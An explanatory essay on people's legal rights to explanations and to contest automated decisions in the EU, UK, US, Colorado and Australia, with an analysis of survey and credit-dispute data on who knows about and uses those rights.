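# Who can actually use explanations and contest decisions made by AI systems

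## What rights do people have to an explanation and a challenge, and what does using them take?

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person with no more than nominal human involvement. Banks use automated decisions to grant or refuse loans, insurers to set prices, employers to sift applicants and public agencies to stop benefits. Legislatures have been giving people rights over such decisions for about fifty years. American lenders have had to give or offer their reasons for refusing credit since 1976, and France restricted purely automated decisions in 1978. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, extends the French approach to every member state, and newer laws in the EU, Britain, Colorado and Australia expand or narrow it. Most of these laws have very little effect until the affected person acts.

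The leading European case on what explanation a person can demand began with a phone contract at €10 a month. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, called CK in the court papers, because of an automated credit check by the scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Her credit score was in fact good, according to the blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority. An Austrian court found, in a final decision, that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic of the check, or even a proper reason for withholding it. She still did not have the information, so she went to court in Vienna to enforce the decision. The Vienna court was unsure what the company had to hand over and sent questions to the Court of Justice of the EU in 2022. The Court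 of Justice answered them on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the judgment, summarises what CK was owed. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation. If the company believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against hers. A national law cannot rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

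CK's victory was real but limited. The Court of Justice interprets EU law and leaves the dispute itself to the national court, so she had to go back to Vienna. The Vienna court had already taken the view that she was entitled to a minimum list of items, according to *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a note by the Geneva banking-law centre CDBF. The proceedings so far had concerned the reasons for the refusal, and no court had yet considered whether the refusal was wrong.

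An explanation is a statement to the affected person of why the system decided as it did. CK spent years asking for one. Contestation means arguing that a decision was wrong and asking for a different one, as CK might do by saying that the scorer had mixed her up with somebody else. Recourse means changing one's own circumstances, for instance by paying off a debt, so that the same system decides differently next time. In human review, a person with the power to change an automated decision reconsiders it. A law can grant any of these four without the others, and several laws do. A counterfactual explanation, such as "with a longer payment history you would have passed", can help a person seek recourse even when it gives no hint that the data were wrong.

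### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

CK's claim rested on Article 15(1)(h). Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation what data it holds about them. Under point (h), an organisation that makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers must also supply "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences. The request is normally free. The organisation has a month to answer and can take two more months if the request is complex.

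Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, is authorised by law, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

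For years, the word "solely" in Article 22 seemed to give companies an easy way to avoid the rule. A scoring company could say that it only supplied a number and the bank made the decision, while the bank could say that one of its employees had looked at the number. The Court of Justice closed much of this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau (C-634/21). A person refused by a lender had asked SCHUFA how it arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that if only the lender's act counted, the applicant would have a right to information from the lender, which did not have it, but not from the bureau, which did. Without this ruling, CK's case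 against Dun & Bradstreet, which never refused her anything itself, would have been much harder.

The exact boundary of "draws strongly" is still unsettled. Article 22 probably does not apply when a loan officer really weighs the score against other factors and sometimes overrules it, but it still applies when the officer just clicks "confirm".

### Prohibition or right?

The first sentence of Article 22 has a second ambiguity that matters more for who benefits. A "right not to be subject" to automated decisions could mean that a company may let software decide until somebody objects, much as people can opt out of direct marketing. It could also mean that, outside the exceptions, the company may not let software decide, whether or not anyone objects.

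In the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that Article 22(1) lays down a prohibition in principle, which is breached even if the person concerned never invokes it. Europe's data protection authorities had already adopted this reading in joint guidelines in 2017. The legal scholar Luca Tosoni argued in 2021 that the article instead gives people a right they must invoke. He pointed out that the drafters put it in the chapter on individual rights, directly after the right to object, and that where they wanted a ban, as with sensitive data in Article 9, they wrote that the processing "shall be prohibited". Both points are fair, but the exceptions to Article 22(1) support the prohibition reading. If people had to object, their silence would already allow the decision, so it would be strange to require explicit consent as well. People who fall under the contract or consent exception can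 also still demand human intervention, so those exceptions would take away almost nothing if the main rule only let people object and get a human.

If Article 22 is only a right to object, it does nothing for people who have never heard of it, but if it is a prohibition, it protects them as much as anyone else, provided that a regulator enforces it. Even under a prohibition, though, the exceptions can leave people to act for themselves. A lender that decides applications by software will often argue that the decision is necessary for the contract. If the argument succeeds, the prohibition no longer applies, and the applicant has to claim for herself the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision. The number of people who must rely on their own initiative therefore depends largely on how broad the contract exception is, whether the main rule is called a right or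 a prohibition.

### What an American refusal letter must contain

American law, by contrast, mostly leaves lenders free to automate their decisions but requires them to write to the applicant afterwards. Two statutes govern this letter, called an adverse action notice.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor must tell an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it denies the application, it must either state its reasons or tell the applicant that she can get them by asking within 60 days. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the creditor to give the principal reasons and to make them specific. A creditor cannot say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

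These rules are binding, but they require less than the Court of Justice does. The official commentary on Regulation B advises against listing more than about four reasons. It also allows the creditor to name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant, so the creditor can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who receives such a notice may well have to guess how the factor counted against them.

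The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers anyone who takes adverse action because of something in a consumer report, the file that a credit bureau or background-check company keeps on a person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, notes in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that this includes employers, landlords and insurers. They must give the person a notice that identifies the company that supplied the report, states that this company did not make the decision and cannot explain it, and describes the person's rights to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. If the decision relied on a credit score, the notice must include the score and the main factors behind it. The company that supplied the report generally has 30 days to investigate a dispute.

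Neither statute requires anyone to reconsider the refusal. An applicant who gets a false debt removed from her file can apply again, but the lender does not have to reopen the old application. An employer whose software ranks CVs without using a consumer report also does not have to give rejected candidates notice under either statute.

Lenders now use machine-learning models in which hundreds of variables interact, and the CFPB published two circulars on how existing rules apply to them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) took the position that creditors cannot use a model too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. The 2023 circular warned creditors against just ticking the closest reason on the regulation's sample form, which suffices only if the reasons on it are specific and are the principal ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12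 May 2025, along with others on how thoroughly bureaus must investigate disputes and on algorithmic scores in hiring, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*.

A lender that uses a neural network owes applicants the same notice as it did before the circular was withdrawn, because a circular interprets the law and creates no duty of its own. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the notice rules in Regulation B remain in force, as does the official commentary, which has long dealt with scoring systems. The commentary requires that the stated reasons relate to factors the system actually scored, and that the creditor disclose a principal reason even when the applicant will not understand its link to creditworthiness. The withdrawal did remove the regulator's plain public statement that complexity is no excuse, which was useful to anyone writing a complaint and warned lenders that the regulator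 was watching.

### The newer laws in December 2026

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies to high-risk AI systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those for hiring, credit scoring, and access to education and public benefits. Someone seriously affected by a decision made with such a system can demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. According to the guide *EU AI Act Article 86* by Agent Liability EU, the demand goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, and the right covers decisions in which a human took part. It therefore fills the gap left by the word "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 does not grant a right to human review or to a different decision.

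It is unclear whether anyone can yet use the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal on 24 July, amended the Act shortly before its main provisions were due to start. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* says the change moved the obligations for high-risk systems listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, specifies that the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on that reading it has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until 2 December 2027.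 A court might reject that argument, but an ordinary job applicant would find it hard to bring the first case.

The postponement also affects the duty in Article 26(11), part of Section 3, to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) reports that the amending law entered into force on 27 July and lists this duty as subject to a grace period. For now, Europeans may have a right to an explanation under the AI Act without receiving the notice that would prompt them to ask for one.

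Meanwhile, the EU is considering changes to the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to state when automated decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026), a coalition of digital rights groups, objects that this shifts the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states were not keen on the change either. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note for their negotiators, reports that the April compromise text keeps the structure of a prohibition with limited exemptions.

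The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, keeps one of the Commission's ideas about the contract exception. Under one of its recitals (preamble text that guides interpretation), an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. At present, a rejected applicant can argue that software is hardly necessary because the bank employs loan officers. The recital would remove that argument. The article would still look like a ban, but more refusals would fall under the exception, where the applicant has to ask for a human.

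The negotiators are also arguing over which Article 15 requests a company may refuse or charge for. The Commission wanted to let companies refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection, and to lower the burden of proof for calling a request excessive. The May draft gives requesters more protection. The company must demonstrate an abusive intention, and repeated requests are not automatically excessive. But the draft's examples of abuse include requests made with the intention "to adversely affect a judicial procedure". Someone who wants her data to fight a refusal in court could first have to argue over whether that phrase covers her request.

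None of this is law. The member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and the European Parliament expects to have its own position in February (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Negotiations between the institutions can begin only after that (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Until they end, Articles 15 and 22 apply as they stand, together with the two judgments.

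Britain has already made the change that the Council resisted. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Outside cases involving sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, an organisation may now make significant decisions by software alone without meeting one of the old exceptions, but it must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act helpfully clarifies that a decision is solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement. But in ordinary cases, the protection now consists of safeguards that people must use themselves.

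Colorado's two AI laws have caused a good deal of confusion. The first, the Colorado AI Act of 2024, would have imposed a duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, impact assessments, and a right to appeal adverse decisions. After a postponement, it was due to start on 30 June 2026, but reports that give that date describe a law that never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed SB 26-189, which repeals the Act and replaces it with a lighter law, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explain. The new law starts on 1 January 2027. It covers technology that "materially influences" consequential decisions about consumers, a wider test than the GDPR's "solely", and sets requirements on transparency, documentation and consumer rights, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The firm warns that a pending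 lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay the start, but the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) advises companies to prepare for January regardless.

From 10 December 2026, amendments to Australia's Privacy Act passed in 2024 will require organisations to say in their privacy policies if they use computer programs to make decisions that significantly affect people, or to do something substantially and directly related to making those decisions. The policies must list the kinds of decisions and personal information involved. This duty gives people no right to an explanation of an individual decision or to human review. An Australian refused a loan could learn from the lender's privacy policy that it uses software for some loan decisions, but the duty would not require the lender to explain the refusal.

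### From decision to remedy

Legal sociologists have a standard account of how grievances are dropped before they reach a remedy, which William Felstiner, Richard Abel and Austin Sarat set out around 1980 in an article subtitled "Naming, Blaming, Claiming". People first have to recognise that they have been harmed (naming). Then they have to hold somebody else responsible (blaming) and ask that person or organisation to do something about it (claiming). A dispute exists only once the other side rejects the claim. Most injuries drop out well before that, so court records are a poor guide to how much harm there is and who suffers it.

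Software makes the early stages worse. A worker who breaks an arm knows it. An applicant who gets no reply from an employer does not know whether a person read the application, and somebody who receives a high insurance quote may never suspect a better one was possible. Blaming is hard too, when one company produces the score and another acts on it. For an automated decision the path looks roughly like this:

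1. **Noticing that software decided.** An American refusal letter arrives without anybody asking for it, but it need not mention software. The GDPR requires organisations to disclose automated decisions in their privacy information, which people tend to see, if they see it, long before the refusal.
2. **Knowing the right.** The person has to know that she can ask for reasons or a human, and the answer depends on the country, the sector and how much a human was involved.
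3. **Understanding the reasons.** "Length of residence" is a reason. Whether it suggests an error in the file takes some further thought.
4. **Filing.** She must find the right addressee and meet the deadline, such as the 60 days for requesting a creditor's reasons. For CK the right addressee was a scoring company with which she had no contract.
5. **Bringing evidence.** A challenge needs payslips, bank records or a corrected credit file, and sometimes information that only the company has.
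6. **Getting a real review.** Somebody with the power to change the decision has to look at the case afresh. A reviewer who sees the same score on the same screen and confirms it has added little.

The first five depend mainly on the person and whatever help she has. The last depends on the organisation or the court.

A small disadvantage at each step can grow into a large one by the end. Suppose that people in one group pass each of the first five steps with probability 0.9, and people in another with probability 0.8. The chance of passing all five is then 0.9⁵, or 59%, for the first group and 0.8⁵, or 33%, for the second. The gap grows from 10 percentage points at each step to 26 points over all five. The first group is 1.125 times as likely to pass any single step and 1.8 times as likely to pass all five. In general, with pass rates p and q and n steps, the ratio between the groups' chances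 of finishing is (p/q)ⁿ, which grows with each added step when p is greater than q.

This also gives a rough way to estimate the effect of a reform. If companies had to tell everyone, clearly and at the time, that software had made the decision, the first step would disappear for both groups. With four steps left, the completion rates would rise to 66% and 41%, and the ratio between them would fall from 1.8 to 1.6. A step that is equally hard for both groups lowers both completion rates without changing the ratio. If only 5% of each group managed the fifth step, about 3.3% and 2.0% would finish. The gap would then be just over one percentage point, so the two groups would seem to fare about the same if compared only in percentage points.

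The calculation assumes that the second group passes every step at the same rate. This is doubtful because people within a group differ, and those who get through the early steps are likely to be more capable or more stubborn. In an extreme case, half of the second group is certain to pass every step and the other half passes each step with probability 0.6. The group's pass rate at the first step is still 0.8, but 54% of it now gets through all five, because most of those remaining at the later steps are people who never fail. If the first group is split evenly between people with pass probabilities of 1.0 and 0.8, 66% of it finishes, and the ratio between the groups is only about 1.2. Raising a survey's gap in awareness to the fifth power therefore doesn't give the gap in remedies. Estimating that gap requires knowing who remains at each step and how much the groups still differ.

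A ban, by contrast, requires none of the six steps from the affected person. If a regulator stops a lender from making unlawful automated decisions, an applicant who would have given up at the first step benefits as much as one who would have gone to the EU court in Luxembourg. But the regulator still has to find out about the practice, and complaints are one way it does. If mostly educated and well-off people complain, the regulator may focus on the decisions that affect them.

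## Who in Europe knows these rights and uses them?

In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), published a survey covering the early steps people take from decision to remedy. The research firm Invior ran the survey in April 2025 among its citizens' panel, and 1,480 members completed it. The trade outlet PPC Land (2026) reports that 37% did not know they had a right to human review of automated decisions. By comparison, 89% knew they could ask an organisation what it does with their data, and 81% knew they could have the data corrected or deleted.

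The share of Dutch adults who don't know about human review is probably higher than the survey found. Invior invited 10,000 panel members, and only 15% completed the questionnaire. People who join a panel and finish a questionnaire about algorithms are likely to be more interested in the subject than other adults, and the online survey excluded people who avoid the internet. Invior weighted the answers by age and gender, but this doesn't correct for differences in education or interest. The margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points covers only random sampling error.

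Some of the 63% of respondents who said they knew about the right to human review were probably guessing. Invior had also listed a made-up right, "I have the right not to be treated by a computer", and 37% believed in it. If a share k of respondents really knew about human review and everyone else said yes 37% of the time, then k + 0.37(1 − k) = 0.63, which makes k about 41%. This correction is probably too large. The made-up right resembles the opening of Article 22, the "right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions, so some of the people who believed in it may have half-remembered the real one. The share of this sample who really knew about human review was probably between 41% and 63%.

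Digital skill apparently doesn't teach people about their right to human review under Article 22, perhaps because very little that they do online would bring it up. PPC Land reports that people who rated their own skills low were the most likely to be wrong about their rights in general. But 40% of the most skilled group also thought they had no right to human review, slightly more than in the sample as a whole. If both figures are correct, the less skilled groups taken together did at least as well on this question as the most skilled.

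### Noticing a decision and complaining about it

More skilled respondents were more likely to think they encountered algorithms every day: 88% of the most skilled thought so, against 44% of the least skilled. Invior also described six situations and asked how likely it was that algorithms processing personal data were behind them. Most respondents (87%) thought this probable or very probable for party-supply adverts that follow someone around social media. Only 39% thought so for a string of rejections from large employers, and 36% for a man who has waited years for social housing and is never invited to a viewing, while others in his position are.

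The housing story was true. The man, whom the AP calls Jason, asked the housing organisation for his data and learned that its software had miscalculated his income and filtered him out at the first stage. Nearly everyone in the survey knew of the right he used, but about two-thirds did not see software as a likely cause, and people who don't suspect software have little reason to ask for their data. The low figure for job rejections is less clearly a mistake. Human recruiters can also reject the same person many times, and a 2020 report by the Netherlands' human rights institute, which the study cites, found only that more than one in ten employers used algorithms to select or assess applicants.

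Invior then asked whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about the respondent without being able to explain why. Nineteen per cent, about 280 people, said yes. They mentioned impersonal job rejections, blocked accounts, unjustified fines and refused loans. The question did not mention software, so people such as bank clerks may have made some of these decisions, although PPC Land calls them automated. Of this group, 44% complained to the organisation, 5% went to the AP, and 39% made no complaint.

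The 44% is the closest figure in these surveys to a propensity to contest, meaning the chance that a person will challenge a wrong decision against them. It is a loose estimate because nobody checked which of the decisions were wrong, and people may remember the refusals they challenged better than the ones they accepted.

Among those who did nothing, 31% did not know that they could complain, 27% did not know where or how, 20% thought the matter too minor, and 18% saw no point. People in the focus groups that Invior held afterwards said they would not know where to start and doubted that anyone would believe them. Better information could have raised the share of people with an unexplained decision who complained to roughly 67% at most. This assumes that the two groups who lacked information don't overlap and that everyone in them would have complained once told how, which would add 23 percentage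 points (58% of the 39% who did nothing). The actual gain would be smaller, because some of them would have learned how to complain and then decided that it was hopeless. Also, 44% of all respondents said they needed no more information about protecting their data from algorithms.

The figure for contact with the AP looks too high. Five per cent of 19% is about 1% of respondents, or some 140,000 people in a country with 14 to 15 million adults. The law firm Linklaters reports that the AP received just over 13,500 complaints and tips on all subjects in 2025, over 75% more than the year before. At that rate, the AP would need ten years to hear from 140,000 people, even if nobody contacted it about anything else. The 5% is based on only about 14 respondents, so chance alone could explain much of the gap. Some respondents may also have phoned for advice or written to a different body. Still,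 surveys that ask people whether they have used a right tend to find more users than appear in the records, and the European data have the same problem on a much larger scale.

### Schooling matters more than money

The best evidence on differences by education is older and covers far more people. In March 2019, ten months after the GDPR began to apply, the polling company Kantar interviewed 27,524 people across the 28 countries then in the EU for the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey. *The General Data Protection Regulation* (European Commission, 2019), which summarises the results, reports that 41% had heard of "the right to have a say when decisions are automated". The question gave the example of an algorithm deciding on a loan. This was the least known of the six rights that the interviewers read out. The best known was the right of access, at 65%, and 27%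 of respondents had not heard of any of the six.

In the Netherlands, one of the best-informed countries, 87% of people had heard of the GDPR and 82% knew that a data protection authority existed. In France only 44% had heard of the GDPR, and in Spain only 40% had heard of an authority. Awareness across Europe as a whole is therefore probably lower than the newer Dutch survey suggests. The French figure may be low partly because France has had its own data protection law since 1978, and people there could know their rights by that law's name.

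Rughiniș, Rughiniș and colleagues (2021), in *From Social Netizens to Data Citizens*, reanalysed the individual answers. They gave each person a score from 0 to 12, with one point for having heard of each of the six rights and a second point for having used it. They then regressed the score on schooling, age, gender, size of community and trouble paying bills, and reported standardised coefficients. These show how much the score changes, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. Compared with leaving education by age 15, staying until 20 or later had a coefficient of 0.33, and leaving between 16 and 19 had one of 0.21. The coefficient for trouble paying bills was only −0.075.

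The raw coefficients exaggerate the contrast a little, because one predictor is a yes-or-no category and the other has three levels. About a third of respondents stayed in education until age 20 or later, so that category has a standard deviation of 0.47. Its coefficient therefore corresponds to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations in the score between the longest- and the least-schooled (0.33/0.47). If the answers about bills have a standard deviation of around 0.6, which is plausible for a question like this, people who struggle most of the time score about 0.25 standard deviations lower than people who almost never do (2 × 0.075/0.6). By this estimate, schooling matters nearly three times as much as money trouble, rather than more than four times as much.

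The effect of money is still uncertain. Trouble with bills is a measure of hardship, and a thrifty pensioner on a very low income may report none. Educated people also earn more on average, so some of the apparent effect of schooling may come from income. The model has no terms for country, so differences between, say, Romania and the Netherlands could also affect the coefficients. All these social characteristics together explained only 13% of the variation in scores. A cautious reading is that, among people with similar schooling, those who had trouble with bills were only slightly less likely to know and use data rights. Money could matter much more at later stages, which the score doesn't cover, when someone has to collect evidence or pay a lawyer.

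When Rughiniș and colleagues added people's digital habits to the model, the coefficient for long schooling fell to 0.20 and the one for bills to −0.04, while the share of variation explained rose to 24%. Part of the advantage of the educated thus seems to come from how they use the internet. People who shopped online or changed their privacy settings tended to score higher, while heavy users of social networks tended to score very slightly lower.

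The same pattern shows up in their second analysis, which sorted respondents into four clusters by digital habits and knowledge of the GDPR. The "off-line citizens" rarely use the internet and know little about data rights. The "social netizens" are on social media all the time and don't know much either. The "web citizens" use the internet moderately, mostly avoid social networks and know more than average, and the "data citizens" do a lot online and know the most. People's schooling strongly predicts where they end up, as the shares from Rughiniș and colleagues show:

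| Left education | Off-line citizens | Social netizens | Web citizens | Data citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 15, or no schooling | 57.6% | 19.1% | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| At 16–19 | 22.1% | 34.7% | 18.7% | 24.6% |
| At 20 or later | 9.4% | 30.0% | 19.7% | 40.9% |
| Still studying | 2.0% | 50.6% | 4.1% | 43.2% |

The share of data citizens also varies by occupation. More than half of managers are data citizens, compared with 22% of the unemployed and 9% of the retired. Many of the managers are no doubt data citizens because their employer sent them on a GDPR course. The unemployed send out the most job applications, so they probably encounter hiring software more than anyone else. Nearly half of them are social netizens, who are online every day, so giving this group internet access would not help.

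The paper has no breakdown by schooling for the right to a say in automated decisions, but its averages make a rough estimate possible. Under the scoring above, a group's average for a single right is the share who had heard of it plus the share who had used it. For automated decisions the averages were 0.02 among off-line citizens, 0.24 among social netizens, 0.68 among web citizens and 1.00 among data citizens. If people in the same cluster are alike whatever their schooling, the average for the least-schooled is

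0.576 × 0.02 + 0.191 × 0.24 + 0.156 × 0.68 + 0.078 × 1.00 ≈ 0.24,

and for those who stayed in education to 20 or later it comes to 0.62. Over the whole sample the average was 0.49 when 41% had heard of the right. Scaling by the same proportion suggests that about 20% of the least-schooled had heard of it and about 52% of the longest-schooled. The true gap may well be wider, because within each cluster the better-schooled probably know more too.

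A gap this wide at an early step would affect the final outcome unless a later step offset it. But the gap was measured in 2019, and the people who left school by 15 are mostly old. Some of it will have closed as they died, whatever governments did to raise awareness.

### Did 8% of Europeans really use the right?

The European Commission's summary reports that 8% of the people interviewed had exercised their right to have a say when decisions are automated. That is about 2,200 people, or one in five of those who had heard of the right. This is consistent with the overall average of 0.49, since 41% had heard of the right and the remaining 0.08 must come from people who said they had used it.

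Taken literally, the 8 per cent figure is very hard to believe. It would mean that about 35 million people aged 15 or over in the 28 countries had been subject to a serious decision made by software alone, found out about it, known the right and invoked it. The GDPR was only ten months old at the time, and although the EU directive it replaced had included a similar right, hardly anyone had heard of that right. So many requests would also have kept every bank and insurer in Europe busy.

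More likely, respondents understood "have a say" much more loosely than a lawyer would. Someone who rang the bank about a refused card payment, or argued with an insurer over a quote, could truthfully have answered yes. The Dutch survey supports this reading. In it, 19% of respondents had received an unexplained adverse decision, and 44% of those had complained to the organisation, which is 8.4% of all respondents. The two surveys asked different questions in different years, so the close match is partly luck. But it suggests that 8% is a believable figure for people who have ever disputed a decision that nobody could explain to them, and far too high for people who have ever made an Article 22 request.

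This also affects the regression, because Rughiniș and colleagues' score gives extra points for use. If educated people are more likely to describe a phone call to the bank as exercising a right, some of the education gap in the score comes from how people describe what they did. The figures on having heard of a right are more reliable, although people overclaim that too, as they did with the made-up Dutch right.

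### Britain, where use and knowledge come apart

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), tracks whether people know their rights and use them. For its *Public Attitudes on Information Rights Survey 2025* (2025), the research company Savanta surveyed 8,019 adults online. To include people whom online surveys miss, it also telephoned 500 people with little or no digital familiarity, whom the ICO calls digitally disengaged. This group makes up about 7% of the population, and nearly half of those interviewed by phone were 75 or older.

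Among people online, 76% knew that they had at least one of the listed data rights by law, compared with 56% of the digitally disengaged. Since 2024, the ICO has recorded gains in awareness and use among people online, but not among the disengaged. Most of the disengaged also rely on others, with 68% usually getting help from family or friends for anything on the internet. The ICO also found that only 28% of them report nuisance calls and texts, compared with 55% of people online, and that the most common reason for not reporting was not knowing how. Reporting a spam text is one of the easiest complaints to make, so presumably even fewer of the disengaged would manage to challenge a credit decision.

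The ICO's headline figure for use is also 76%, the share of the online population who had exercised at least one information right. The ICO counts asking a company to stop its marketing emails, and even looking up a privacy policy, so a person can be counted without ever having disputed anything. The ICO highlights growing recognition of the rights to erasure, to copies of one's data, to be informed and to limit how organisations use the data. The survey provides evidence about data rights in general but little about automated decisions.

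Only a small minority had exercised every right on the list. People with a vulnerability, which the ICO reports separately from disability, were more likely than others to have done so (10% compared with 4%), but less likely to know that all of these were legal rights (13% compared with 18%). People aged 18 to 34 and those aged 75 and over were equally likely to know all the rights (13%), but 10% of the younger group had exercised all of them, compared with 2% of the older group.

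One explanation is need. People with a vulnerability were more likely to have been victims of a data breach (67% to 50%), and someone whose data has leaked has good reason to write to companies, whether or not they know which law they are relying on. If this is right, whether people use their rights depends on the problems they have had as well as on what they know, and having more problems partly makes up for knowing less. That would count against the idea that data rights serve only the educated and comfortable.

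The other explanation is careless answering. In any long online survey, some people answer yes to every question, and they would be recorded as having exercised every right and suffered every kind of breach. Only a few per cent of respondents need to do this to produce a six-point difference. This is a serious possibility because the vulnerable group claimed to have used all the rights nearly as often as it claimed to know them. Even if the result is genuine, it can't show whether richer or poorer people benefit more, because vulnerability is not the same as low income. It does show why researchers shouldn't infer use from awareness alone.

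MLex's *Trust in organizations’ use of personal data declines, UK privacy regulator says* (2026) reports that awareness of information rights rose again in the ICO's latest survey, which covered more than 7,800 adults. Satisfaction with how organisations respond to requests also rose, but more than a quarter of respondents said they trusted organisations with their data less than they had a year earlier.

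### Nobody has counted the requests

None of these surveys or complaint counts links actual Article 22 requests to the income or education of the people who made them. The surveys record what people remember or claim. The complaint counts record real behaviour, but only by people who went to a regulator, usually after an organisation had ignored or refused them, and they don't include education or income.

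The 2019 Eurobarometer comes closest to showing who uses these rights. GESIS, the German social science archive, holds the dataset in its *Eurobarometer Data Service*, so a researcher could break down by education the 8% who claimed to have used the right. The result would show which Europeans report having had a say in an automated decision, but the 8% total is so implausible that it would not be a good guide to who has made a request.

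Complaints to the AP don't show how many people use their rights over automated decisions. Linklaters reports that most of the complaints in 2025 concerned GDPR rights, chiefly access and erasure, and gives no separate count for automated decisions. Some of the access complaints may well stem from such decisions. Jason found the error in his housing application through an access request, and CK's case against Dun & Bradstreet in Austria was also about access. A regulator that files such cases under "access" will record almost no Article 22 complaints, even if software caused many of the problems. The complaints also show that organisations regularly answer access requests late or not at all, which the AP began investigating in early 2026.

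Companies could count the requests they receive, but the GDPR does not require them to publish the number. Many are still working out how to handle them. The AP has been preparing a checklist for companies on the rights of people subject to algorithmic decisions, according to Security Management's *Privacywaakhond gaat bedrijfsleven helpen bij gebruik algoritmes*.

Lenders are in the best position to find out who uses these rights. A bank already knows every loan applicant's income, often their occupation, and whether its software turned them down. If it also logged who then asked for a human review and what the reviewer decided, it could compare those people with everyone else it had refused, without relying on a survey or anyone's memory. A regulator could ask a handful of large banks for this comparison.

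## Who disputes credit decisions in the United States, and who gets redress?

In the United States, researchers can study disputes in credit files instead of asking people what they remember. Sandler (2021), in *Disputes on Consumer Credit Reports*, did this for the CFPB with about five million anonymised files from one of the three nationwide credit bureaus. The study covers car loans, student loans and cards that people opened between 2012 and 2019. Disputes were most common among people with low credit scores and in majority-Black neighbourhoods (census tracts), as these shares of accounts with a dispute on record show:

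| Type of credit | Majority Black | Majority white | Black-to-white ratio | Majority Hispanic | Majority Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | 2.8% | 0.8% | 3.5 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Student loans | 2.4% | 0.9% | 2.7 | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| Credit cards | 4.7% | 2.5% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| Store cards | 1.4% | 0.6% | 2.3 | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Sandler also reports that 2.1% of all credit cards have a dispute, which is lower than the share in any of the four kinds of neighbourhood. The two calculations must count accounts differently, so the ratios between neighbourhoods are safer to use than the shares themselves.

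The figures come from dispute flags, the notes that lenders must add to a credit file when they report information a customer disputes. A flag doesn't show what the customer objected to or whether she was right. The researchers saw each file only once a quarter, so they may have missed disputes that lenders settled within a few weeks. Some of the gap between neighbourhoods could therefore come from how long lenders take to settle disputes rather than how often customers file them.

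For car loans, student loans and store cards, people with credit scores below 620 made up roughly twice as large a share of disputers as of other borrowers. Sandler suggests that they may have more errors in their files or check them more often. Sandler also notes that they are refused credit more often, and that a refusal based on a credit report triggers an adverse action notice telling the applicant about the right to a free copy of the report. When Sandler compared people of the same age and credit score in areas with similar incomes, the gap between majority-Black and majority-white areas shrank but did not disappear.

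If the notices are part of the reason, that counts in favor of the American approach. An unrequested letter reaches people who would never have looked up their rights, just when they have a reason to care. But Sandler's data don't show who received a notice. The average disputed car loan had been on file for 856 days before the flag appeared. That delay is equally consistent with people looking at their file only after a refusal and with the lender making its mistake in the third year of the loan.

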